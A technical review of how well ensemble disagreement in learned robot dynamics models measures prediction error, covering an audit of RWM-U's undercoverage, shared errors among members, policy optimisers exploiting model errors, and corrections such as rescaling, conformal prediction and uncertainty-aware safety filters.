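The Robotic World Model is a neural network that Li, Krause and Hutter built to simulate ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, so that a policy could be trained in simulation. Their follow-up, RWM-U, uses an ensemble of five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward. In November 2026, Singh published an audit of this disagreement, using the original team's released model and new ones trained to the same design. The audit's main horizon was 100 steps, or two seconds, the length of the rollouts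 RWM-U uses to train policies.

Disagreement within the released ensemble ranked its errors well. Over 20 trajectories, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was +0.90 at 100 steps. This is partly because errors tend to grow along any rollout, so a step counter would also rank them to some extent. But disagreement did better than the counter at every horizon from 8 steps on. Over the full 368 steps of the test, a correlation of +0.42 remained after Singh removed the effects of trajectory and step. Disagreement was therefore better at identifying which trajectories would have large errors than at identifying when those errors would occur within a trajectory.

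The scale was much worse. In this table, each row averages over all steps up to the stated horizon.

| Steps | Error-to-spread ratio | Coverage at ±1σ | Coverage at ±2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |

If the errors were Gaussian and σ were too small by a factor k, coverage at ±1σ would be 2Φ(1/k) − 1, so 4.6% coverage would imply a k of about 17. Singh had to multiply σ by 31 to reach 68% coverage, because the real errors included more very large ones than a Gaussian distribution would produce. At one step the factor was 6.6. A band of ±2σ around this ensemble's predictions would have contained 9% of the recorded values over two seconds.

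The distinction between ranking and scale predates this audit. Singh names *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 study by Lu, Ball and colleagues, as the closest precedent. The study compared several uncertainty penalties under the kind of data shift that policy training causes, and reported their rank and linear correlations with the true model error. Neither correlation changes if every spread is a hundred times too small, so coverage adds information that these correlations can't provide.

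### Shared layers and shared rollouts

Some of the shortfall comes from how RWM-U builds and runs its ensemble. The five members share layers that hold 89% of each member's parameters, so they can differ only in how they process the output of those layers. The released evaluation code also feeds the average prediction back to all five members at every step, which keeps their disagreement from building up.

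Singh tested both effects. The table shows coverage at ±1σ over 100 steps.

| Ensemble | Trajectories | Average fed back | Each member follows its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, shared layers | 20 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Newly trained, shared layers | 4 | 8.2% | 46% |
| Newly trained, five separate networks | 4 | 15.3% | 60% |

Separating the rollouts made a larger difference than training separate networks, but separate networks also helped. When the average was fed back, they lowered the error-to-spread ratio at 100 steps from 10.5 to 5.2. Some of that drop came from lower error rather than greater disagreement, and the separate networks together had 3.5 times as many parameters. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the ratio still improved by a factor of 1.8, but four trajectories were too few to confirm an effect of that size.

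The right-hand column is more relevant to both readings of an ensemble, because both need rollouts that keep one member throughout. The 60% for separate networks is about what five exact posterior samples would give. On 20 held-out trajectories, ensembles of three separate networks reached 48%, and three exact posterior samples would give between 45% and 52%. Comparing the results with 68% obscures this fairly favourable finding.

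It is still weak support for the posterior reading. The figure of 60% rests on four trajectories from two episodes, and coverage at ±1σ doesn't test the tails. The one-step results, in which no error has yet accumulated, are also less favourable. For the separate networks, the mean squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, while sampling only five members from an exact posterior would account for a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The ratio was 7.6 for the new ensemble with shared layers and 174 for the released one.

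The predicted noise couldn't make up the difference. Each member also outputs a variance, but the released code trains it by drawing a random prediction and penalising its squared error. If the mean prediction misses by 0.2, the expected loss is

0.2² + σ_m²,

which is lowest when the predicted standard deviation σ_m is zero. The Gaussian likelihood would instead favour a σ_m of 0.2. In the released model, σ_m was more than 1,800 times smaller than the error at one step. RWM-U doesn't use this variance for its penalty, but another designer might reuse the code and rely on it.

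### Limits of the audit

These results come from one robot, one gait on flat ground and one 200-second recording. The released model may have been trained on the same ten episodes, and no file records its training data to rule this out. On newly trained models, Singh found no clear effect of such overlap at one step, but at 100 steps the error-to-spread ratio on training episodes was 0.65 times the ratio on held-out ones. The released ensemble's coverage on new data could therefore be lower than 4.6%.

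Noise in the recorded states could shift the figures in the opposite direction, because the audit compares predictions with those states and so counts any noise in them as model error. The recording probably contains little noise, since it comes from a physics simulator.

The audit also judges RWM-U by its coverage, which its creators never claimed to achieve. They use disagreement as a penalty, not as an interval, and a larger penalty weight can make up for a spread that is too small by a constant factor. The penalty applies to one step at a time, so poor coverage at 100 steps doesn't show that the penalty fails. Coverage over that many steps matters more for a cost that accumulates over an episode. Singh didn't test the rollouts that RWM-U uses for policy training, which assign one ensemble member to each simulated robot.

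Singh's second audit uses the same released model and recording as the first and repeats its uncertainty figures, so it is not independent evidence about coverage. Singh also states that no independent group has reproduced the results. The second audit adds policy training, which the first left out. Singh built a separate physics model of the robot and used it to test policies trained inside various learned simulators.

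When the original team's policy walked in some of these simulators, the ensemble members disagreed two to four times as much as in the released one. A policy trained in one of these simulators with the same penalty weight learned to end its simulated episodes almost immediately, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. So a larger spread doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, even if it improves coverage, and the penalty weight has to suit the scale of the members' disagreement.

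The second audit also shows that any test using recorded trajectories can miss states that another policy would visit. Singh trained policies in single-network simulators without a disagreement penalty, and all of them fell over in the physics model. In the simulators, they visited states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original team's policy did. Coverage measured on the recording is little evidence of coverage in such states. A designer therefore needs to collect test trajectories with the policy that the safety claim is about, and to measure coverage again when the policy changes.

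### How common undercoverage is

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tests ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. Intervals of ±2σ contained 42.2% of the correct values on average over five test simulations, and between 5% and 67% on individual ones. Intervals computed from ten exact posterior samples would contain about 90%. Nine of the networks had almost the same average error, about 2.5%, and shared a bias.

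The tenth network trained badly and had an error of 6.7%. Its poor predictions widened the intervals and raised coverage to between 65% and 67% in three of the test simulations, so better coverage does not always mean better models.

Greenbury and colleagues got more mixed results on four simulated physical systems, which were deterministic and so had little or no noise to separate from model error. For each system, they trained one network to produce eight different predictions from random inputs, using a training score that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. They averaged the gap between stated and actual coverage over levels from 5% to 95%. After a single prediction step, which covers four time steps, the gap was 4 percentage points for both a simple flow and a quantum fluid. It was 12 points for a turbulent flow and 20 for a chemical reaction, and in both cases coverage was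 too low. Coverage typically worsened over 100 time steps.

These eight predictions come from a single network, so Greenbury and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about deep ensembles. But they show that coverage can be nearly right when training rewards it directly, and that the same method can fail on a harder system.

There is less evidence within reinforcement learning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) remarks that deep ensembles have good coverage in some examples but rarely match Gaussian processes. In the earlier examples, some ensembles in *HopCast* stayed overconfident, while the redrawn rollouts of Frauenknecht and colleagues spread too widely.

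Undercoverage is common enough that a designer should expect it, especially over long rollouts, but its size varies too much for a figure measured on one system to be assumed for another. In the Robotic World Model alone, the coverage of five-member ensembles over 100 steps ranged from 4.6% to 60%, depending on how the members were trained and rolled forward.

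## Why members can agree and still be wrong

Shared layers and rollouts that feed back the average explain part of the shortfall that Singh measured, but fully separate networks can all make the same mistake too. Members can agree on a wrong answer where data are plentiful, and they can agree far from any data. The second case contradicts the usual assumption, restated in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that members agree within the data and disagree outside it.

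### The error that all members share

Suppose five members predict that a robot will move by 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05 and 2.10, and it moves by 3. For any true value y and any M predictions with average f̄,

(1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The left side is the members' average squared error, which is 1.005 here. On the right, their shared error contributes 1 and their disagreement contributes 0.005. The standard deviation between members is 0.07, so the truth lies 14 standard deviations from their mean. The disagreement term doesn't contain y, so it would still be 0.005 if the robot had moved by 300.

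Adding members helps very little in this case. The expected squared error of the mean of M members is b² + v/M, where b is the average error of networks trained this way and v is the variance between them. With b = 1 and v = 0.005, it is 1.001 for five members and 1.00001 for 500. The worst-member rule is hardly better, because the highest of 500 Gaussian predictions would be about 2.2, only 0.2 above their mean.

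Jiménez and colleagues divide the shared error into two parts in *Position*. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best function the network could represent. Estimation bias is the further systematic error of the networks that training produces. They expect approximation error to vanish for networks that are flexible enough, but finite data and regularisation, such as weight decay, still cause estimation bias. For example, a tyre may grip up to a certain speed and then suddenly slide, and regularised networks may all smooth out this change in the same way.

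One recommendation is to treat an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and check for bias separately on held-out data. This is sensible, but it does not provide the upper bound on the cost that a safety claim needs.

The architecture can also limit disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks, which process data about connected objects, converged to very similar functions. The ensemble members agreed even when the inputs shifted and errors grew. The ensemble then improved the log-likelihood score by less than 3% over a single network. Training each network separately therefore doesn't guarantee diversity, though the size of the effect may differ for most dynamics ensembles because they use other architectures.

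### A model class that cannot express the dynamics

More data can make the problem worse if no setting of the model's weights describes the real system. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) call this model inadequacy in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Enough data will usually identify the best setting, but that setting still makes wrong predictions.

Suppose a robot moves by 1 per step on the left half of a floor and by 3 on the right half, plus noise with variance 1. The designer's model uses a single number θ for the average movement everywhere, and half of the data come from each side. With a broad prior, the Bayesian posterior for θ has a mean of about 2 and a variance of about 1/n after n transitions. Its standard deviation is about 0.1 after 100 transitions and 0.01 after 10,000. The true average movement on the right half, 3, is therefore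 about 10 posterior standard deviations from the mean after 100 transitions and about 100 after 10,000.

If the policy exceeds its budget whenever the average movement on the right half is above 2.5, then after 100 transitions the posterior probability that it exceeds the budget is about 3 in 10 million. The policy nevertheless exceeds its budget, so the posterior reading would fail even if the members were perfect posterior samples.

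*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the model closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the distribution that produced the data. That model depends on where the data come from. If 90% of the transitions came from the left half of the floor, the posterior would concentrate on 1.2 instead of 2. The theorem assumes independent observations, and a learning robot's observations aren't independent, but there is little reason to expect dependence to remove the problem.

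Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise can still lead to the right regression function. But credible sets, the regions that hold a stated share of the posterior, can be unreliable when the model is wrong. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that their coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

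One proposed remedy changes what the posterior optimises. Bayes' rule favours individual models that fit well. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, instead choose the distribution Q over models that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p_Q(x_i) + KL(Q, prior)/n,

where p_Q is the prediction averaged over Q. If we apply this to the robot's movements without using its position, Q settles with half its weight near θ = 1 and half near θ = 3, however much data arrive. Five draws would include one near 3 about 97% of the time. But the weights reflect how much of the data each model explains best. If only 1% of the data came from the right half, five draws would include one near 3 only about 5% of the time. A rare danger could therefore still be missing from the ensemble.

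In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) fitted networks of different sizes to 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). The large networks fitted it well. The small ones could not, and the disagreement between them failed to show where they were wrong, even within the range of the training data.

They then used networks with only four hidden units to plan in Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. The planner gave long rollouts less weight when the ensemble members disagreed. This worked early in training, but performance consistently collapsed later, presumably because the members had converged on similar wrong parameters. In a separate test with 20 members, disagreement also became a weaker indicator of error as training went on.

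The members' predicted variance became a better indicator of error, and planning with it avoided the collapse. Predicted noise tends to absorb systematic error, which makes it harder to separate noise from ignorance but can therefore provide a useful warning. Predicted variance combined with disagreement tracked the error best throughout.

However, Talvitie and colleagues show that predicted variance can also fail. In their deterministic corridor task, an agent wins a prize if it reaches the end just as a status light reaches full intensity, and all the prize lights then turn on together. The status light's pattern depends on the past two steps, but the model receives only one, so it can't predict whether the agent will win. It gives each prize light an independent 1/3 chance of turning on, which puts the chance of winning at 1/9 with two prize lights and 1/59,049 with ten. With ten lights,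 simulated rollouts almost never include the prize, so their returns look nearly certain. If the prize lights signalled a crash instead, the model would give the crash a negligible probability.

Modern dynamics models have far more than four hidden units, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that networks of reasonable size can represent Acrobot. A larger network fixes the lack of capacity, but it can't supply missing information. If the car's sensors don't record whether the floor is wet, each member has to make the same prediction for a wet floor as for a dry one when the sensor readings match. Adding members doesn't help either, so the designer has to change the inputs or the model class.

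### Policies that find the shared errors

The errors discussed so far are in fixed places, but a policy optimiser steers the policy towards them. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, calls this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even an accurate model can rank policies in the opposite order from the true dynamics.

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 policies, each with a true expected cost of 16, which exceeds the budget of 15. Each member's cost estimate has a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance 5, and errors are independent between policies. The optimiser picks the policy with the lowest predicted cost, averaged over the members. The table shows the expected prediction for that policy at different levels of shared error variance among the members.

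| Members | No shared error | 80% of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 15.3 | 9.5 |

An ensemble of 100 members nearly removes the underestimate if the members' errors are independent. If they share most of the error, increasing the ensemble from five members to 100 raises the prediction by only 0.1.

Selection also sharply reduces coverage. With five members and 80% of the variance shared, a band of ±4.1 around their mean contains the true cost for about 95% of the policies. But it almost never contains the true cost of the chosen policy, which the mean underestimates by about 6.6. The members' predictions vary no more for this policy than for the others, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even the highest prediction is typically around 10.5, so the policy also passes the worst-member rule.

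In practice, similar policies have similar errors, so 1,000 candidates give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of finding an underestimate. But an optimiser that adjusts a policy step by step searches for low predicted costs much more efficiently than one that picks from a random list. Coverage measured on recorded laps is therefore a poor guide to coverage on the laps of an optimised policy.

Cost critics have the same problem. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that an algorithm that updates the policy to reduce its estimated cost when the limit is active severely underestimated costs and often violated the limit. These low estimates can also become training targets for other states, which spreads the error. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) adds that a constant error in a reward critic doesn't change which action looks best, but in a cost critic it can change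 whether a policy appears to stay within the budget, because the budget is an absolute number.

Both papers therefore use an upper confidence bound on the cost. The second paper computes this bound from an ensemble of critics, so the bound protects against errors that differ between critics, but not against an error they all share.

In a small task from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), policies trained from scratch on a single learned reward sometimes failed. Those trained from scratch on a five-member ensemble all did at least as well as the policies used to learn the reward. Individual networks mistakenly gave high rewards to unfamiliar transitions, and averaging across the ensemble reduced these errors.

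*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied ensembles that score the answers of language models. The ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because their members sometimes shared error patterns. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), such ensembles help most when their members already differ before the final stage of training. Adding members is useful if they make different errors, but may not be if they are all trained the same way.

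Optimisation doesn't always exploit a model's errors heavily. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on an Acrobot task, over three seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that short predictions and replanning at every step kept the differences small. However, short predictions are not enough to check a cost limit over a whole episode.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

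Even a rollout that starts in an unfamiliar state may move into familiar ones. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the dynamics model used by Dreamer, an algorithm that learns from camera images. The model compresses past observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and predicts how that state changes.

Berger and colleagues trained two versions of the model on four simulated control tasks, with five runs of each version per task. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. For each run, Berger and colleagues selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They used the model to predict 50 steps from each state and compared the predicted body positions with those the real simulator produced under the same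 actions.

From familiar starts, the error grew while disagreement between members stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same level, even though the error kept growing. The model also consistently overestimated rewards. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received real images along the way, so the overestimation arose when it continued from its own predictions.

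Berger and colleagues suggest that the model pulls rollouts back towards states that are common in its training data. In two-dimensional plots, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow of rollouts from familiar starts. By contrast, an ordinary ensemble that predicted a running robot's physical state became unstable and showed high uncertainty. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for this pull as qualitative. They measured the mismatch between disagreement and error directly, so it is better established.

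This could be a serious problem for a safety constraint, although the experiments measured reward, not cost. If most of the recorded driving is safe, a model that returns to familiar states will tend to predict safe driving, even after an action that would make the real car crash. Adding more networks to the five is unlikely to help, because they only measure disagreement along a rollout that a single latent model generates, and they could all still agree once that rollout has returned to familiar states. Because one model generates the rollout, the experiment doesn't directly test an ensemble in which each member generates its own.

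Disagreement between members can also stop identifying the worst predictions when behaviour is unfamiliar. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, August 2026) tested five separately initialised predictors of a simulated running robot, all built on the same frozen image encoder. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 under actions from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) under random actions. In a follow-up test, unusual starting situations and unusual later actions each weakened the relationship.

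The near-zero correlation means only that disagreement under random actions didn't indicate which predictions were worse, not that disagreement was low. The study also measured error in the encoder's own features, so neither the error nor the disagreement would reflect anything important that the encoder discarded.

The correlation varied by type of model. In tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar behaviour, it was 0.776 for three runs of one other model and 0.417 for three runs of another. Vakalis also added a measure of distance from familiar data to the disagreement score, which slightly improved the ranking for the original five predictors but slightly worsened it for both other models.

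## Correcting the uncertainty or refusing to act on it

If held-out trajectories show that the ensemble members disagree too little, a designer can widen the uncertainty or keep the policy away from states where the model may be wrong. Widening the uncertainty is the natural first step because it leaves the networks unchanged and needs only some extra data.

### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction multiplies the members' spread σ by a factor k. To make the band f̄ ± kσ contain 68% of the recorded values, the designer computes |e|/σ for every held-out prediction and sets k to the 68th percentile of these ratios.

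A single factor k rarely suits a whole rollout, because the prediction error can grow faster than the ensemble's spread. For the released Robotic World Model, Singh needed a k of 6.6 at one step and 42 over 368 steps. Using 42 throughout would make the band about six times too wide at the first step. The designer can fit a separate factor for each horizon instead.

Singh fitted such factors on nine of ten episodes and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each episode. Coverage at ±1σ came within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon. But at 100 steps, coverage at ±2σ was 84% instead of 95%, because a factor that suited typical errors was too small for the largest ones.

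At ±2σ, the rescaled band still missed 16% of the values instead of the intended 5%. These misses matter most for safety because a race car usually has room for a typical error and crashes from a large one. The designer could fit k to the 95th percentile instead, but estimating a high percentile takes many more independent trajectories.

Rescaling was also less reliable on episodes the model had never seen. Singh trained new models on five splits of the data, and pooled coverage at ±1σ over 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly the nominal 68%. Yet only 72 of 180 separate checks, each on one held-out unit at one horizon, met the calibration criterion. In the pooled figure, bands that were too wide offset bands that were too narrow.

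A wider band is a better uncertainty set because it is more likely to contain f*, but its members are still not posterior samples. Stretching the five members that predicted moves between 1.90 and 2.10 away from their mean by a factor of 14.2 gives predictions of about 0.6, 1.3, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.4, a range that contains the robot's actual move of 3. If the policy exceeds its budget whenever the move is above 2.9, one stretched member in five predicts an overrun. Treating the members as posterior samples would give a 20% probability of an overrun, but that number reflects five random seeds and the choice of k, not how well the data support each prediction.

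### Recalibrating the predicted distribution

A single factor can't correct a distribution that is lopsided or has the wrong shape. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more flexible correction for learned dynamics. Let F be the model's cumulative distribution for one coordinate of the next state, so that F(x′) is the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one that occurred. For each probability p, the designer measures

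R(p) = the share of calibration transitions with F(x′) ≤ p,

fits a smooth curve to R, and replaces F with R(F). For example, if 25% of the real values fall below the model's 10th percentile, then R(0.10) = 0.25, and the old 10th percentile becomes the new 25th.

Malik and colleagues added this step to PETS, in a variant that draws each next state from one Gaussian fitted to the members' pooled predictions. They refitted the correction on held-out data after every trial. On three simulated control tasks, the recalibrated version did at least as well as the original, and on HalfCheetah it reached top performance with half as much data.

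Malik and colleagues also tested recalibration on ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, using a single network with dropout. The reward penalised wasted goods and unmet demand equally, and their total fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. Unmet demand fell from 17,358 to 9,327, but waste rose from 3,148 to 7,466. Better calibration can therefore improve the total reward while increasing one harm, so limiting that harm still requires its own constraint. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration should also improve safety, but their experiments measured reward.

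This correction doesn't support treating the ensemble as either posterior samples or an uncertainty set. It applies to the total predicted distribution, which combines noise with disagreement between members. The planner samples from that distribution anew at every step, so there is no separate cost for each member.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, keep noise and disagreement apart by using intervals of the form

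f̂(x) ± (γ_1 u_A(x) + γ_2 u_E(x)),

where f̂ is the prediction, and u_A and u_E are the estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They choose the ratio of γ_2 to γ_1 that gives the best intervals on validation data, then scale both until coverage is right. On 17 datasets, the intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from two methods that each calibrated only one kind of uncertainty. For a dynamics model, a separate γ_2 would let the designer enlarge only the error that persists along a rollout. However, these were ordinary prediction tasks without a policy, so the benefit for control is untested.

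### Conformal prediction

Neither rescaling nor recalibration guarantees anything about the next trajectory. Conformal prediction does, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Applied to whole trajectories, it has four steps:

1. Train the ensemble and set aside N trajectories that it has not seen.
2. Give each of these a score, such as the largest value of |e|/σ over all its steps and coordinates.
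3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let C be the score in position p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If p is larger than N, C is infinite.
4. Use the band f̄ ± Cσ for the next trajectory.

The next score is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ if the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The same argument gave a miss rate of 1/(M + 1) for the worst member, but here it applies to recorded trajectories, so the members don't have to be exchangeable with f*.

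Suppose nine calibration trajectories have scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5, 3.9 and 8.0. For 80% coverage, p is 8 and C is 3.9. If the ensemble predicts a position of 2.0 with a spread of 0.1, the band runs from 1.61 to 2.39. For 90%, C is 8.0 and the band runs from 1.2 to 2.8. For 95%, p is 10 and the band is infinite, because a finite band at that level requires at least 19 trajectories.

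The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set may be lower. With 19 trajectories and a target of 95%, about 14% of calibration sets produce a band with true coverage below 90%. Using more trajectories reduces this risk.

Scoring whole trajectories makes the band cover every step at once. Calibrating each of 100 steps separately and adding up the risks would require 99.95% coverage per step for a total of 95%, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration points. Neither approach produces the band that the safety theorems assume, which must contain f* at all states and actions. Azizi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at every input from finite data unless its intervals are infinite. Conformal prediction therefore improves the uncertainty set for trajectories like the recorded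 ones, but it doesn't change the case for treating the ensemble members as posterior samples.

### When the policy changes

Laps driven by one fixed policy under unchanged conditions can be exchangeable. Suppose the designer calibrates the band on laps of policy π_0 and then uses it to train π_1. The new policy may drive faster, or optimisation may steer it towards states where the band is too narrow, so its scores no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. Calibrating on new laps of π_1 would restore exchangeability, but the car would have to drive those laps before the band was valid.

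*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives more weight to calibration points near the planned state and action. Each point has weight w_i = ρ^distance, with ρ at most 1, and the unknown new score has weight 1. If the calibration weights add up to only 4, the unknown score holds 1/5 of the total. A 90% interval is then infinite, and stays infinite until the calibration weights add up to at least 9, so the method gives no finite bound where the data are too sparse.

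The guarantee for one planned state and action is

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − Σ w̃_i d_i,

where w̃_i is the normalised weight and d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if calibration point i traded places with the new one. The designer can't observe these d_i, so the size of the loss in coverage is unknown. Losses also add up over a plan, and a loss of 0.05 at each of 20 steps would leave no guarantee at all. Srinivasan and colleagues report better safety than controllers with fixed error bounds or none, on a simulated car and a simulated quadcopter.

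Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the band after each outcome. One common rule is

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + ν(δ − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and ν is a small step size. A miss lowers δ_t and widens the next interval. If δ_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. This keeps δ_t between −ν and 1 + ν, so after T predictions the miss rate differs from δ by at most (1 + ν)/(νT). With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 predictions, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points, however the policy changes.

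*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is a recent example of work on adaptive conformal inference for systems in operation. But a correct long-run miss rate doesn't protect a car in any particular bend, and the adaptive rule widens the uncertainty band only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.

### An alarm instead of a band

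Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, use conformal prediction to decide when to stop trusting an ensemble. In their simulations, a car with known dynamics drives past a pedestrian, and ten small networks predict where the pedestrian will go. The method measures the networks' disagreement as the variance of their predictions in the direction in which they differ most. If this variance exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction, the car does not use the predictions and instead avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

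The alarm was calibrated to go off falsely in about 4% of ordinary cases. It did so in 4.4% of them and detected 91.3% of unusual behaviour. In the unusual cases, the pedestrian first walked normally and then ran at the car. The full controller avoided every collision and passed the pedestrian in 60% of ordinary runs. Without the alarm, the car passed in 70% of ordinary runs but hit the pedestrian when the pedestrian ran at it. Each controller was simulated 20 times, and even 20 independent runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%.

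The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed dangers. The score measures only disagreement, so the alarm can fail to go off when all ten networks are wrong in the same way. In a second test with a larger prediction model, the alarm was calibrated for a 4% false-alarm rate per prediction, but it falsely flagged 13.9% of ordinary trajectories because one alarm was enough to flag a whole trajectory. The fallback is safe because of the assumed maximum speed, so its safety doesn't depend on treating the ensemble as either posterior samples or an uncertainty set.

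### Planning inside a certain set

Fitted corrections are least reliable where there are no data to fit them, such as on a bend that no one has driven at full speed. A designer can keep plans out of such regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) does this with a filter called UPSi. When the agent proposes an action, UPSi looks for a plan whose first action is as close to it as possible. The plan must satisfy the safety constraints in every predicted state, stay within a set of states where the model's uncertainty is low and its predictions should be accurate, and end in a region where the system can remain safe.

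The certain set compares disagreement with noise. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the measure for each one is

g = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²),

where σ_A² is the estimated noise variance and σ_E² is the variance between the members' mean predictions. A state and action belong to the set if the average of g over all coordinates is at least ξ. With one coordinate and ξ = 0.9, the disagreement can have a standard deviation of at most a third of the noise. If the noise is 0.1, a disagreement of 0.03 gives 0.92 and passes, while 0.05 gives 0.80 and fails.

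Averaging g over coordinates can hide severe disagreement about one of them. The simulated drone has 12 coordinates and a threshold of 0.9. If g is 0 for one coordinate and 1 for the other eleven, the average is 0.917, so the state passes however much the members disagree about that coordinate. The ratio also depends on a good noise estimate. Learned variance can absorb an error that all the members share, which raises g where the model is wrong.

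Inside the certain set, UPSi surrounds its predicted trajectory with a tube. In one dimension, the tube's radius grows as

r_{n+1} = L r_n + b + ε,

where L is how much the dynamics stretch a small deviation, b is the largest disturbance and ε bounds the error from treating the dynamics as locally linear. Starting from r = 0 with L = 1, b = 0.02 and ε = 0, the radius is 0.2 after ten steps. If the position must stay below 1.0, the centre of the tube must then stay below 0.8.

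UPSi uses disagreement only to determine where it may plan, not to widen the tube. The proof that the tube contains every reachable state therefore assumes that the model has negligible bias inside the certain set and that no member underestimates the noise. These assumptions replace the usual requirement that an uncertainty set contain f*. Within the certain set, the averaged prediction stands in for f*, and the individual members are neither posterior samples nor separate candidate worlds. If all members shared an error of 0.01 per step and L = 1, the real trajectory would be 0.1 away from the predicted one after ten steps, but the tube would be no wider.

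Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the tube on a cart-pole system, and it contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. They had trained the model on plentiful data and treated the constants in the formula as known, so this checks the construction of the tube but not the assumptions about bias.

Their learning experiments use a simpler version that, as they acknowledge, breaks the formal guarantee. It leaves out the linearisation error, checks certainty only along the centre of the tube, and allows constraint violations with a heavy penalty. If no valid plan exists, it continues an earlier one, and once that runs out it executes the agent's own action. The drone's tube contains only 40% of the predicted Gaussian's probability, a setting they found by grid search.

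In tests with eight seeds per task, UPSi allowed fewer constraint violations during learning than XMPSC, the earlier ensemble-based safety filter by Gronauer and colleagues. The difference was largest on the cart and the drone, and agents earned similar rewards with both filters. The table shows how often each filter failed to find a plan during training and how often it changed the agent's action during evaluation, with the latter given as a range across seeds.

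| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid plan, UPSi | 11 | 382 | 430 |
| No valid plan, XMPSC | 142 | 3,660 | 664 |
| Actions changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

Frauenknecht and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from keeping plans out of uncertain regions. This is plausible, but the filters also build their tubes differently and use different solvers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certain set. Computing a plan for the drone took 10 to 26 seconds, far too slow for real flight.

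### Treating uncertainty as failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR) trains a second policy as the safety filter, so it doesn't need to solve a planning problem at every step. This training takes place entirely in the learned model. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. Otherwise the rollout ends with a reward of −100, whether the robot fell over or only entered a state where the model is uncertain. A small penalty discourages the filter from blocking more actions than necessary.

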